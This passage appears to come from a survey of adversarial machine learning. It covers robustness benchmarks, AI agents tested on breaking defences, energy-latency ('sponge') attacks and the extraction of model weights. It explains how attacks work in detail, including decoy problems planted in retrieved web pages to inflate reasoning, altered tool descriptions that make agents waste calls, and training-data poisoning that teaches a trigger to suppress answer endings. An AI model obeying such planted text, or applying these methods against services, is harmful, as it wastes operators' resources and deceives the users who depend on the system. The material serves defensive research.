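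In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Most of the designers had tested their defences with standard attacks that the defences happened to disrupt. An adaptive attack is a much better test because it is designed for a particular defence, but someone has to design a new one each time.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

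AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, was an attempt to get most of the benefit without the custom work. It runs four attacks in turn and counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the ordinary loss
- the same method with a loss based on ratios of logit gaps, which doesn't change if a defence multiplies all the logits by 100
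- a search for the smallest change that flips the answer
- the Square Attack, which uses no gradients

The user can't choose bad settings because there are none to choose. Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models and, according to Talluri, found lower robust accuracy in all but one case, often by more than ten points. Several defences published in 2019 and 2020 score below 2% on today's leaderboard, and one of them scores exactly zero.

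RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack and admits only models whose gradients the attacks can use. It excludes defences that make random choices or solve an optimisation problem for each input, which rules out most purifiers. Its maintainers accept that adaptive attacks are valuable, but they argue that such tests take too long and can't be standardised. When someone supplies a stronger attack, the maintainers record the result and rank the model by the lower score.

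Those corrections show how a fixed test can mislead. Three entries add a component to a robust network that is also on the list. In each case, the addition appeared to improve the network until someone specifically attacked the added component.

| Added component | Network without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under the strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
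| MeanSparse, on a 70-layer network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, on a 94-layer network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

For the first entry, the stronger attack included images computed on the original network. For the other two, it replaced the gradients of the added component with useful ones. The best scores given above for ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and the L2 budget come from networks with MeanSparse and were measured only with AutoAttack, so they may be a little too high.

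AutoAttack misses some attacks on plain networks too. Talluri cites one later method that did better on 16 of 20 defended models. Scionis and colleagues built ensembles of attacks for each norm, drawing on a larger pool, and these matched or beat AutoAttack on most of 13 models. AutoAttack is also slow. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) needed 5.4 hours on a high-end graphics processor to test one large ImageNet model with it on 1,000 images.

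The rule against randomness keeps some new defences off the main list. Habibi and colleagues report 76.63% on CIFAR-10, more than the leader, for a network trained without adversarial images. Its units behave like coupled oscillators with random starting states. They tested it with a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 random draws, and used black-box and transfer attacks to check for masking. These checks are sensible, but DiffPure scored its 71.29% under the same kind of test, so outsiders need to test the network with an adaptive attack before anyone relies on the result.

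### Letting AI agents break defences

If adaptive attacks are scarce because they take so much labour, AI agents might supply them. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to test whether language models can write such attacks. They searched the text of more than 600,000 papers, narrowed these to 211 clearly distinct defences with public code, and tried to run each one. They could not get most of them running within a few hours, usually because the software was outdated. The final set has 51 implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 defences rewritten as clean exercises for a self-study course.

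An agent receives the defence's code, 1,000 images, a budget and, optionally, the paper, and must return altered versions of the images. An attack succeeds if it cuts the model's accuracy to less than half its original value, so grading is automatic. Human specialists do the same task when they test a defence.

Carlini and colleagues guided the agents through four steps: run the defended model, make its calculations differentiable, try a single gradient step, then extend this to PGD. In March 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. Of the 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 running, made 22 differentiable and broke 11. It never found a way to fix misleading gradients, which is the skill needed for adaptive attacks. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences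 written for an old version of the TensorFlow library.

By July 2025, Carlini and colleagues had raised the share of defences broken in real code to 30% with Claude Opus 4, which also broke 79% of the exercises. An ensemble of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises. No later scores appear to have been published, and the July figures are a poor guide to current agents, which handle much longer software tasks. In the March tests, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, so cost was already no obstacle. Breaking a defence doesn't always refute the paper that proposed it, since Carlini and colleagues may have run some defences with poor settings.

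### Whether small-norm robustness matters

Robust accuracy, even when measured perfectly, covers only a narrow range of attacks. Real attackers don't have to keep every pixel within 8/255 of its original value. They can use a bright sticker, rotate the picture or choose a different one. Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can foresee all the conditions a model will meet, so accuracy under one attack protocol shouldn't count as general robustness.

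Robustness also falls quickly outside the test conditions. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network with PGD training scored 46.95% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, where guessing would score 10%. Talluri describes a benchmark that tested 16 models with nine types of attack at 20 strengths. Average results had improved over time, but accuracy under the worst attack for each model was below random guessing. Some of that drop is due to the worst case including the strongest attack settings.

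*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study of 21 robust ImageNet classifiers, argues that making a model robust does not necessarily make it categorize images more as people do, as some had hoped.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, so whether to use it depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. On ImageNet, the average robust model in VanillaBench loses 8.5 points of accuracy on clean images and scores 46.7% under attack, where an ordinary model would score about zero. If all errors are equally harmful, adversarial training reduces total harm only when attackers alter more than about 15% of inputs, and few services face attacks that often. If an error caused by an attacker does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 0.2%. Adversarial training therefore makes more sense for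 a content filter than for a photo album.

Defenders of the benchmarks reply that small-norm robustness is a minimum requirement. An attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones, so a model that fails at 4/255 is not safe against anyone who controls the pixels. The budget also fits some real attacks. Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past an automated moderator must keep it recognisable to human viewers, and changes of at most 16/255 were enough to do this against leading commercial models. RobustBench's maintainers add that work on norm-bounded robustness has helped with other problems, including transfer to new tasks, interpretability and resistance to some kinds of change not covered in training.

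Critics have not agreed on a better measure. Wang and colleagues propose one that needs no attack. It checks whether the places where a model is most sensitive line up with the visible edges in the picture, and it took 18 seconds to rank 14 classifiers. Its rankings agreed with those from PGD and AutoAttack for about 84% of pairs of models. But this agreement can't show that the new measure captures anything the attack-based rankings miss. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no general theory connecting it to robustness.

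Scionis and colleagues use the same attacks but compare models across a range of budgets instead of at just one. They rank each model by how far its robust accuracy falls below the best that any tested model achieves at each budget. They repeat this for four norms, including two that measure concentrated changes. This removes the arbitrary choice of a single budget, ε, but shifting the whole image by one pixel still counts as an enormous change.

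## Inputs that make a model waste computation

An energy-latency attack can do damage without changing any of the model's answers. The linear classifier is safe from such attacks on an ordinary processor because its workload is fixed. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2026) points out that the number of multiplications in a conventional image classifier also hardly depends on its input.

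An attacker therefore needs a system with at least one stage whose work depends on the input's content. Many modern systems have several, because developers save money by doing less work on easy inputs. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), calls the common mechanism intermediate-work amplification. An input of ordinary size makes some stage process far more objects, tokens or steps than a comparable harmless input would. The amplification factor is the work caused by the adversarial input divided by the typical work for matched harmless ones. A conventional denial-of-service attack floods a server with requests, but these attacks may need only a few well-formed ones, so limiting the number of requests gives less protection.

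### Skipped multiplications and early exits

After each weighted sum, many networks apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. Some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. On such a chip, even the linear classifier would do more computation for some images than for others. An image with 900 completely black pixels would need only 100 multiplications, but an attacker who brightened each black pixel by 0.001 would force the chip to perform all 1,000. The attacker can't exceed this tenfold increase, because the attack only restores multiplications that the chip would have skipped.

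In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) introduced inputs designed to make a model use more energy and time. For image models, they looked for pictures that leave as few zeros as possible among the network's internal values. An attacker can use the model's parameters to follow gradients towards larger internal values or, without them, use a genetic algorithm. The algorithm measures the time or energy that each of many random inputs takes, keeps the tenth that take the most, recombines and alters them, and repeats.

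The effect on image models was small. Te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2024) report in *The SkipSponge Attack* that the best original result on image classifiers was 3% extra energy. They considered using sponge examples as a baseline for their own experiments on image models but could not reproduce the published results, and the complete code was not public. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) reports that pictures with uniform surfaces work about as well as optimised ones and take much less time to make. Gu and colleagues add that ordinary graphics processors generally don't skip individual zeros, so the attacker has no energy saving to cancel.

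Spiking neural networks are more exposed because their units communicate through brief pulses, and the chips that run them use energy mainly when a unit fires. Raptis and Stratigopoulos multiplied the number of operations by 1.5 to 2.6 while keeping at least 98% of the predictions unchanged. Adding a single fixed pattern to every input increased operations by only 9% to 24%, but the pattern takes about a minute to compute and can then drain a battery-powered sensor continuously.

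Multi-exit networks save computation by checking their confidence after some of their layers and answering once it is high enough. An attacker can force them to run more layers by altering the input to keep that confidence low. Gu and colleagues describe one such attack, DeepSloth, on a network whose first part ran on a small device and the rest in the cloud. The attack sent nearly every image to the cloud and raised the average delay to about 11 milliseconds on two data sets, from 0.5 milliseconds on the easier set (a 22-fold increase) and 7.4 on the harder one (a 1.5-fold increase). When the attacker had access to the parameters, the attack also destroyed most of the network's accuracy, so it was not hidden.

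### Phantom objects and overloaded experts

An object detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes for each object and removes the duplicates by non-maximum suppression (NMS). NMS keeps the most confident box, deletes any others that overlap it heavily, and repeats with the rest. In the worst case it compares every pair, so 100 boxes need about 5,000 comparisons and 10,000 need about 50 million. An attacker can alter the image so that the detector proposes thousands of phantom boxes with little overlap, so few are deleted. In *Beyond PhantomSponges*, Schoof, Koffas and colleagues (2024) increased NMS time this way by up to 550% on a small detector.

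A slower stage doesn't slow the whole system by the same factor. If the stage normally takes a share f of the running time, the attack makes it A times slower, and the stages run one after another, then:

slowdown of the whole system = 1 + f·(A − 1)

If an attack makes a stage that accounts for 10% of a system's running time take ten times as long, the whole system takes only 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9 times as long. Suppose the system normally takes 20 milliseconds and has a deadline of 50 milliseconds. It misses the deadline only if the attack makes that stage take more than 16 times as long.

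In published attacks too, total running time grows much less than the work the attack targets. Gu and colleagues cite the Groundswell attack, which increased the number of candidate boxes 188-fold, from 101 to about 19,000, but total time only 2.7-fold, from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. Under this attack, the detector found only 18% of the objects it had detected before. SlowTrack attacks both the detector and the tracker, which matches new detections to the objects it is already following. It slowed the tracking stage 454-fold on average and the whole camera pipeline 28-fold. In a driving simulator, cars crashed in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% under earlier attacks. Phantom objects do extra harm in a tracker because they stay in its memory. In a later measurement, the average number of tracked objects rose from about 20 to nearly 1,700.

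Attacks on NMS alone look less dangerous in practice. Gu and colleagues report that Monteuuis and colleagues independently evaluated four of them and found that they did not transfer between versions or sizes of the same detector. On a graphics processor, the detector could not produce enough boxes to push NMS past a limit of 100 milliseconds. The evaluation left out a projector-based attack because its code was not public. That attack's designers had reported delays of up to 8.1 seconds.

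A mixture-of-experts language model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Suppose a model has eight experts, each on its own processor, and uses two experts per token. If the load is balanced, each processor handles a quarter of the tokens. If an attacker gets the router to send every token to the same two experts, two processors handle all the tokens while the other six wait, and this stage takes four times as long although the total arithmetic is the same. *RepetitionCurse* (Gu et al., 2025) shows that very repetitive prompts can cause this imbalance, and reports that such prompts made Mixtral-8x7B, an open model with eight experts per layer, take 3.06 times as long to respond.

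### Answers that do not end

Attackers can make language models waste far more computation. If an attack makes an answer that would normally take 500 tokens run to a cap of 32,000, the answer is 64 times as long. With a cap of 2,000 tokens, it would be four times as long. The reported strength of such an attack therefore depends heavily on the cap the operator sets.

The attacker usually tries to delay the end-of-sequence token. If that token had the same probability q at every step, the average answer would be 1/q tokens long, so an average of 500 tokens corresponds to a probability of 0.2%. Lowering the token's logit by about 4.2 at every step would cut the probability to 0.003% and raise the average to 32,000 tokens, if output length were not capped.

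*Sponge Examples* found language models much more vulnerable than image models. Energy use rose 26- to 31-fold on three translation systems and about fourfold on another. The inputs broke into more tokens and produced longer answers. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a 16-letter word that takes four tokens when spelled correctly and seven with one typo. Energy use at most roughly doubled on two sentence-classification tasks, where the model doesn't write an answer, so the headline 30-fold figure applies mainly to text generation.

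They also attacked Microsoft's commercial Azure translator, knowing nothing about its model. A genetic algorithm searched for 50-character inputs that took the longest to translate, and it raised the response time from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds. Some of the translations ran to thousands of characters. The research took about 200,000 queries, which an attacker would have to pay for, but the attacker could then reuse any slow input they found. But Azure seemed to store earlier translations and return them quickly, so exact repeats may not work for long.

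Later attacks needed smaller changes. NMTSloth uses gradients to find a single character or token that, when changed, delays the end of a translation. Gu and colleagues report that it increased processing time on three public systems by 85% to 3,153%. The NMTSloth paper also examined the settings of 1,455 public translation models and found that 1,370 allowed outputs of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical sentence needs.

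*An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (2024) extended the idea to large language models. Its attack uses the model's parameters to optimise prompts that suppress the end-of-sequence token, which made answers roughly 2 to 13 times as long. Gu and colleagues report that the answers typically reached more than 90% of the permitted length. On fine-tuned versions of the same model, whose parameters the attacker had not seen, answers were 1.5 to 2.5 times as long. Suppressing one token also becomes harder as the answer grows. LoopLLM, a later attack, instead pushes the model into repeating itself, since each repetition makes the next more likely.

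Images and video can have the same effect. *VIDDoS* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents a single patch that makes video-language models give long answers to yes-or-no questions about driving scenes. For one model, the average answer grew from 28 to 334 tokens and the delay from 1.1 to 9.4 seconds. The paper lists this twelvefold increase in tokens as a factor of 67, apparently because it averages the ratios for individual videos. Its headline factor of more than 205 comes from another model, which normally answered in two tokens. The tests capped answers at 512 tokens, so the ratio was huge even though the answers were only moderately long.

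### Reasoning that runs too long

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, often using many more tokens than the answer. An attacker can lengthen this reasoning while keeping the answer correct, so the user may notice only a delay or a larger bill.

*OverThink* (2025) makes a model waste computation through text that an application retrieves, such as a web page. The attacker hides a decoy problem in the page, and the model works on it alongside the user's question. Reasoning tokens rose by a factor of up to 46 on one set of questions, 27 on another and 12 on a third. Coding agents used up to 12.7 times as many. *CODE* (2026) also targets systems that look up documents. It poisons the collection they search by adding material that makes the model reason for longer. In both cases the attacker never contacts the model directly, so the attack works only if the system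 retrieves the planted text.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, attacked commercial services directly, using only the length of each answer as feedback. Their method turns a short list of numbers into a prompt with the help of another model's vocabulary, and keeps adjusting the numbers to make the answers longer. To measure the damage safely, they attacked their own server, which had 16 accelerator chips. Only five to ten requests a minute cut its throughput to as little as 1% of normal, and in extreme cases the server stopped working.

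In *ReasoningBomb* (2026), the best version of the attack produced an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens, about seven times as many as ordinary questions did. But problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, produced 12,338 without any attack, so the optimised prompts produced only 1.56 times as many tokens as legitimate hard questions. An operator who can't afford to answer the attack prompts may also be unable to afford large numbers of legitimate hard questions.

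An AI agent can waste even more computation by making many calls to models and tools. Gu and colleagues cite an attack that changes only a tool's written description. Agents that read the altered description still completed the task, but they made long chains of unnecessary calls that raised the cost per query to up to 658 times the normal level.

### Whether other users have to wait

A long answer always uses more of the operator's computation, but it doesn't necessarily delay other users. Modern servers use continuous batching, in which the server produces the next token for each of, say, 16 active requests and admits a new request as soon as one finishes. A runaway answer occupies one place, while new requests continue to enter the other 15 as they become free.

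Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, tested LoopLLM prompts on a server with one graphics card and 16 request slots. Even when these prompts made up 50% to 75% of requests, ordinary users waited only about 3% to 6% longer for their first token, and later tokens arrived about 7% more slowly. The researchers conclude that attackers should target the serving software rather than the model.

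Their own attack, Fill and Squeeze, does so through memory. For every active request, the server stores intermediate results in a key-value cache, which grows with each token. The attacker first fills the cache by sending requests that produce long answers. If the next request in the queue needs more memory than is free, it blocks every request behind it, including small ones that would fit. The attacker then adds just enough load to make the server repeatedly suspend active requests and later restore or recompute their stored results. The attacker can estimate how full the cache is from the delay between tokens in the answers it receives.

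The paper's abstract says users waited 75 to 742 times as long as normal for their first token, while its introduction gives 20 to 280 times. Either range is far worse than the effect of long answers alone. The finding that long answers hardly delay other users applies only while the server has spare memory, and ThinkTrap's requests exhausted the memory of the server they attacked, so the contrast with ThinkTrap is smaller than it looks. A large commercial service has much more memory, so the fall to 1% of throughput on 16 chips is weak evidence about what a few requests would do there.

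Queues can also turn a modest increase in work into a long wait. In the simplest queueing model, the average response time is the service time divided by one minus the load, so doubling the load from 45% to 90% makes it 5.5 times longer. Gu and colleagues' GateDrain attack targets systems that handle easy images on a device and send uncertain ones to the cloud. It raised the share sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%, slightly more than doubling the cloud's work. In a case study of a service near capacity, the 99th-percentile delay for legitimate requests rose more than tenfold.

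### Waste built into the model

The attacks described so far last only as long as the attacker's input. An attacker who interferes with training can make a model wasteful for every user. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, changed the training objective for a small share of the updates:

minimise over θ: L(θ, x, y) − λ·E(θ, x), where E = Σ φⱼ² / (φⱼ² + σ)

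L is the ordinary loss, φⱼ is the output of unit j, and σ is a tiny constant. Each term of E is 0 when the unit outputs zero and close to 1 otherwise, so E is a smooth count of active units. λ sets how much the attacker values waste compared with accuracy. On any input, the trained model produces fewer zeros for the chip to skip. Gu and colleagues report that energy use rose by up to 57% in a simulator, while accuracy stayed within three percentage points of normal. The attacker needs control over part of the training, which an outside contractor might have.

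SkipSponge, the attack by te Lintelo and colleagues, instead edits the biases of a finished model. A unit whose weighted sum averages −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 outputs zero about 98% of the time. Raising its bias by 1 reduces that to 50%. The attacker runs a small data sample through the model, finds the units with the most negative sums, and raises their biases step by step. If a step reduces accuracy too much or fails to increase energy use, the attacker undoes it and moves on to the next bias.

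SkipSponge needs less than 1% of the training data. In te Lintelo and colleagues' own tests, it increased simulated energy use by 1.4% to 13.1%, while sponge poisoning increased it by 0.1% to 38.6% and had a larger effect on most of the image classifiers. In some cases, SkipSponge added little energy use relative to the accuracy lost. On one classifier, energy use rose by 1.4% while accuracy fell from 57% to 52%, and the owner would probably notice the drop in accuracy first. SkipSponge is harder to detect in the parameters than sponge poisoning because it changes them less. Adding noise to the weights or clipping them did not remove it. Adapting these defences to target the biases worked better but ruined some of the models. Cinà and colleagues also found that repairing a poisoned model may cost more than most users can afford.

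Poisoned language models can waste far more computation. Gu and colleagues cite an attack that poisoned fewer than 1% of the training examples to teach a model never to end its answer when a trigger appeared, and the behaviour survived later safety training. Flipping a few bits in the stored weights can also suppress the end-of-sequence token.

*FragToken* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that makes a model waste tokens without a trigger and while barely changing the visible text. A tokenizer normally encodes a common word as one token, but several shorter tokens can produce the same word. The researchers fine-tuned four models to prefer the shorter tokens, and on ordinary questions the models used on average 2.0 to 2.5 times as many tokens as their text required. Breaking every word into the smallest possible pieces raised the factor to 4.1 on one model but cut its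 average accuracy from 82% to 72%, so the final method splits words less aggressively. An operator who checks only the length of the visible text would miss this attack.

### Limits on work

The most dependable defence is a hard limit on computation, because it works whether the extra computation comes from a prompt, a web page or a poisoned model. Even a model trained never to stop will stop when the software reaches its token cap. Asking the model to be brief is less dependable. Gu and colleagues cite a method that shortened answers by 48% this way, but a model can ignore the instruction, and an attacker who controls the prompt can remove it.

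Hard limits also affect honest users who have a good reason to exceed them. A cap of 2,000 tokens reduces the 64-fold attack to a fourfold one, but it also cuts off a long report or a difficult proof. A time limit has a similar effect, and on a busy server it may end an ordinary request that is slow only because of other traffic. Operators can set different caps for different tasks. They can reasonably limit a translation to a few times the length of its input, but nobody knows in advance how much reasoning a new mathematical problem needs.

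A limit, or work budget, must also apply at the right stage. Gu and colleagues distinguish a cap on the work entering a stage from a cap on the results leaving it. In the evaluation of NMS attacks, lowering the maximum number of reported objects from 300 to 10 cut the detector's output under attack from 152–300 boxes to 6–8. The software applied this cap after NMS had compared the candidates, so it reduced the load on the tracker but not the computation in NMS. Capping the candidates entering NMS at 1,000 would limit it to about 500,000 comparisons, whereas 19,000 candidates could require 180 million. Either cap can discard real objects in a crowded street. The distinction hardly matters for a language model, because each token it outputs is also one step of work.

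The best direct evidence for limiting what enters a stage comes from TrackShield, a defence against SlowTrack. Its caps alone cut tracking time under attack from 140 to 13 milliseconds, and removing likely phantoms brought it down to 6. With cautious settings, tracking quality on normal video fell by about one point on a standard scale, but with the most aggressive settings it fell from 57 to 15. The caps protect only the stage where they are applied. In a different tracker, an earlier step that re-identifies each object still took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds spent on tracking.

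An agent that makes 20 model calls, each capped at 32,000 tokens, can therefore still use 640,000 tokens on one request. A limit on the whole request would prevent this, but Gu and colleagues found no defence shown to limit the computation an attack wastes across a whole system.

### Detection, scheduling and pricing

Operators cannot easily reject only the malicious inputs, because inputs that waste computation often look normal. The detectors tested in *ReasoningBomb* missed more than 98% of the attack prompts. *OverThink* reports that filters, paraphrasing and tools for spotting injected instructions were largely ineffective. Repetitive prompts have very low perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. In one comparison in *RepetitionCurse*, they scored 2, while computer code scored 12 and ordinary prose 76. A filter could use this difference to catch them,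 but the paper warns that a threshold strict enough to do so would also reject legitimate code and structured data. It also considers placing the most vulnerable experts on separate processors, which would not require rejecting any prompts but fails for models that use very few of their experts at a time.

For images, cleaning the input can help. Schoof and colleagues resized attacked images and cut NMS time by 90% on a large detector. But an attacker who expects the cleaning may get around it. GateDrain's designers adapted their attack to twelve simple cleaning methods, including compression and blurring, and defeated all of them.

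Scheduling can stop one customer from using up everyone's capacity. The operator gives each account its own budget and serves trusted customers first. An attacker can respond by opening many accounts, and only a limit on total untrusted traffic can contain that. When GateDrain's designers added such a limit, the 99th-percentile delay for honest requests fell from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the cloud then refused 52.1% of legitimate requests from unidentified users, up from 2.8%.

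Pricing can make the attacker pay for the waste. Shumailov and colleagues noted that services could charge per query because they knew the average cost of one. An attacker can exploit this by sending sponge examples, which cost more than the average to process. Charging for each output token removes most of the attacker's advantage. At $1.50 per million output tokens, an example price from Wang, Fan and colleagues, a 32,000-token answer costs 4.8 cents. Ten such requests a minute would cost the attacker about $690 a day. Honest customers with hard questions also pay more, but they use more computation too.

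The token price doesn't cover the delay imposed on other customers, so Fill and Squeeze can be worth its cost to an attacker. The price also doesn't deter anyone who attacks through retrieved text, because the application's owner pays when a hidden decoy on a web page makes a model reason 46 times as long.

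## Recovering a model's parameters and structure

An attacker who only wants to copy a model's behaviour can train another model to imitate its answers. Recovering the parameters is harder, but it lets the attacker compute the exact gradients used to make adversarial inputs. The difficulty depends mainly on the model's size and on how much information each answer contains about the parameters.

### Solving for the weights of a linear model

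If a service returns probabilities, an attacker can convert each one back into a score with s = ln(p/(1 − p)). For the linear classifier, well-chosen inputs make the resulting equations easy to solve. A completely black image scores b, the bias. An image in which only pixel i is white scores b + wᵢ, so subtracting b gives the weight wᵢ. Repeating this for each of the 1,000 pixels recovers the whole model in 1,001 queries.

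Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used random inputs instead, which work equally well and can be sent to the service in a single batch. They needed 41 queries on average to extract two-class linear models trained on a range of data sets. The copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than a billionth.

They also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's prediction service. Copying a digit classifier with 650 parameters took 650 queries and cost 6.5 cents, and the copy agreed with the original on every input tested. The cost of such an attack depends on the number of parameters, not the amount of training data, so a small model can be very cheap to steal even if it was expensive to train.

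A copy can also expose the training data. An earlier attack reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model, but would have needed about 800,000 queries to reconstruct all 40 people in the training set. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to extract an approximate copy of the model, then reconstructed the 40 faces from the copy without querying the service again.

Rounding the probabilities gives little protection. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on their attack. Rounding to two or three places weakened it, but it still worked far better than an attack using only labels. In the linear classifier, turning one pixel from black to white changes a probability near 50% by about 2.5 percentage points. If the service rounds to whole percentages, the attacker sees a change of 2 or 3 points and estimates the weight as 0.08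 or 0.12 instead of 0.1. The attacker can average out this error by repeating the measurement from other starting images.

Returning only labels, without probabilities, works better. The attacker then has to search for points on the decision boundary, which took Tramèr and colleagues about 50 times as many queries. At that ratio, extracting the linear classifier would take about 50,000 queries. The attacker also can't recover the overall scale of the parameters from the labels, because that scale doesn't affect any decision.

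Neural networks have more ambiguities of this kind. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, doesn't change the network's answers. Neither does doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. An attacker can therefore recover, at best, an equivalent set of parameters. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, also warn that a copy's agreement with the original's predictions doesn't show that the parameters match.

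### Reading weights from a network's bends

A ReLU neuron outputs zero until its weighted sum turns positive, so the network's score is made of linear pieces, with a bend wherever a neuron switches on or off. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) used these bends to recover the weights.

Suppose a network with two inputs contains the neuron max(0, 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 3), and the score includes five times its output. The attack on this neuron has four steps:

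1. Move along a straight line through the input space and look for a point where the slope of the score changes. Here the attacker finds a bend at x₁ = x₂ = 0.5.
2. Measure the slope for each input on both sides of the bend. The contributions of all other neurons cancel, leaving a change of 5 × 2 = 10 for x₁ and 5 × 4 = 20 for x₂. The second weight is therefore twice the first.
3. Work out the bias. The weighted sum is zero at the bend, so with weights of 1 and 2 the bias must be −1.5. These are the true values divided by two, and the next layer can absorb the difference.
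4. Find out on which side of the bend the neuron is active. This decides whether the parameters are 1, 2 and −1.5 or −1, −2 and 1.5. The next layer can't absorb a wrong sign.

Once the attacker has recovered every neuron in the first layer, they can calculate that layer's outputs for any input and attack the second layer in the same way. Carlini and colleagues call this "peeling off" a layer.

Deeper layers are harder to recover because the attacker can't set their inputs directly. On average, half of the neurons feeding into a layer output zero for any given input, so one bend reveals only some of a neuron's weights and the attacker has to combine results from several bends. Errors also grow from one layer to the next. An error of one in a million in the first layer became one in ten thousand in the second, which could be enough to ruin the recovery of the third. Carlini and colleagues therefore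 had to refine each layer's weights before moving on.

Their largest network had 100,480 parameters but only one hidden layer, with 128 neurons. Extracting it took about three million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's score never differed from the original's by more than 0.00000003.

### How far the method has scaled

Cryptographers took an interest because a block cipher, a standard type of encryption algorithm, also alternates secret linear steps with public non-linear ones. They worked first on recovering each neuron's sign. The 2020 method generally had to try every combination of signs in a layer, and a layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ combinations.

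Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, replaced this search with "neuron wiggling". The attacker changes the input slightly in a direction that affects the target neuron much more than the others. The change passes through that neuron to the score only if the neuron is active. Comparing the effects of changes in opposite directions at about 200 points usually determines the neuron's sign. On a network with eight layers of 256 neurons and 1.2 million weights, the researchers found all the signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

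That result is only partial, because the experiment started with the weights already known apart from their signs. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, point out that the existing method for finding those weights failed in practice beyond the third layer. They traced the failures to two causes: in deep layers, the measurements often didn't contain enough independent information to determine a neuron's weights, and the attack misclassified bends caused by later layers as bends in the layer under attack.

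After fixing both problems, Liu and colleagues used only queries to extract two networks, each with eight layers of eight neurons. They recovered 99.7% of the weights that affect the output in one network and 99.9% in the other. But most of the weights in such narrow networks are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. The missing weights affected the output on about a quarter of the input range, and a larger search barely reduced this share for one of the networks. With 16 neurons per layer, the full attack stopped at the seventh layer.

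An attacker who sees only labels, and so can't observe bends in the score, can look for bends in the decision boundary instead. The boundary is made of flat pieces and bends where it crosses a point at which a neuron switches. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented the first label-only attack of this kind, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) avoided this exponential growth by following the boundary from bend to bend, and reported extracting a network with 935,370 parameters.

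Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) explain in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that part of the demonstration also used inside information, because the program that recovered the signs in trained networks read the networks' internal states. Their method works out the signs from boundary measurements the attacker has already collected. They used it to carry out what they believe is the first label-only extraction of trained deep networks without inside information.

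| Attack | Attacker sees | Hidden layers | Parameters | What queries alone recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Scores | 1 of 128 neurons | 100,480 | The whole network |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues, 2023 | Scores | 8 of 256 | 1.2 million | The signs only |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | Labels | 3 of 256 and 1 of 64 | 935,370 | Not the signs |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Scores | 8 of 8 | About 25,000 | Almost all weights, enough for 73% of the input range |
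| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Labels | 6 of 16 | About 14,000 | Every neuron active on more than 1% of random inputs |

Ito and colleagues' attack needed 5 billion to 106 billion queries per network. Sending them at 1,800 requests a minute, the limit on Google's image service in 2019, would take about 6 to 110 years. The copies gave the same label as the originals on at least 98% of inputs, but the inputs were random noise rather than real images.

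The number of queries may also rise steeply with depth. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), argues that a single neuron that is almost always active can block a label-only attack, and that this difficulty grows exponentially with the number of layers. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up one of the slowest calculations in such attacks by several orders of magnitude but doesn't remove the need for queries.

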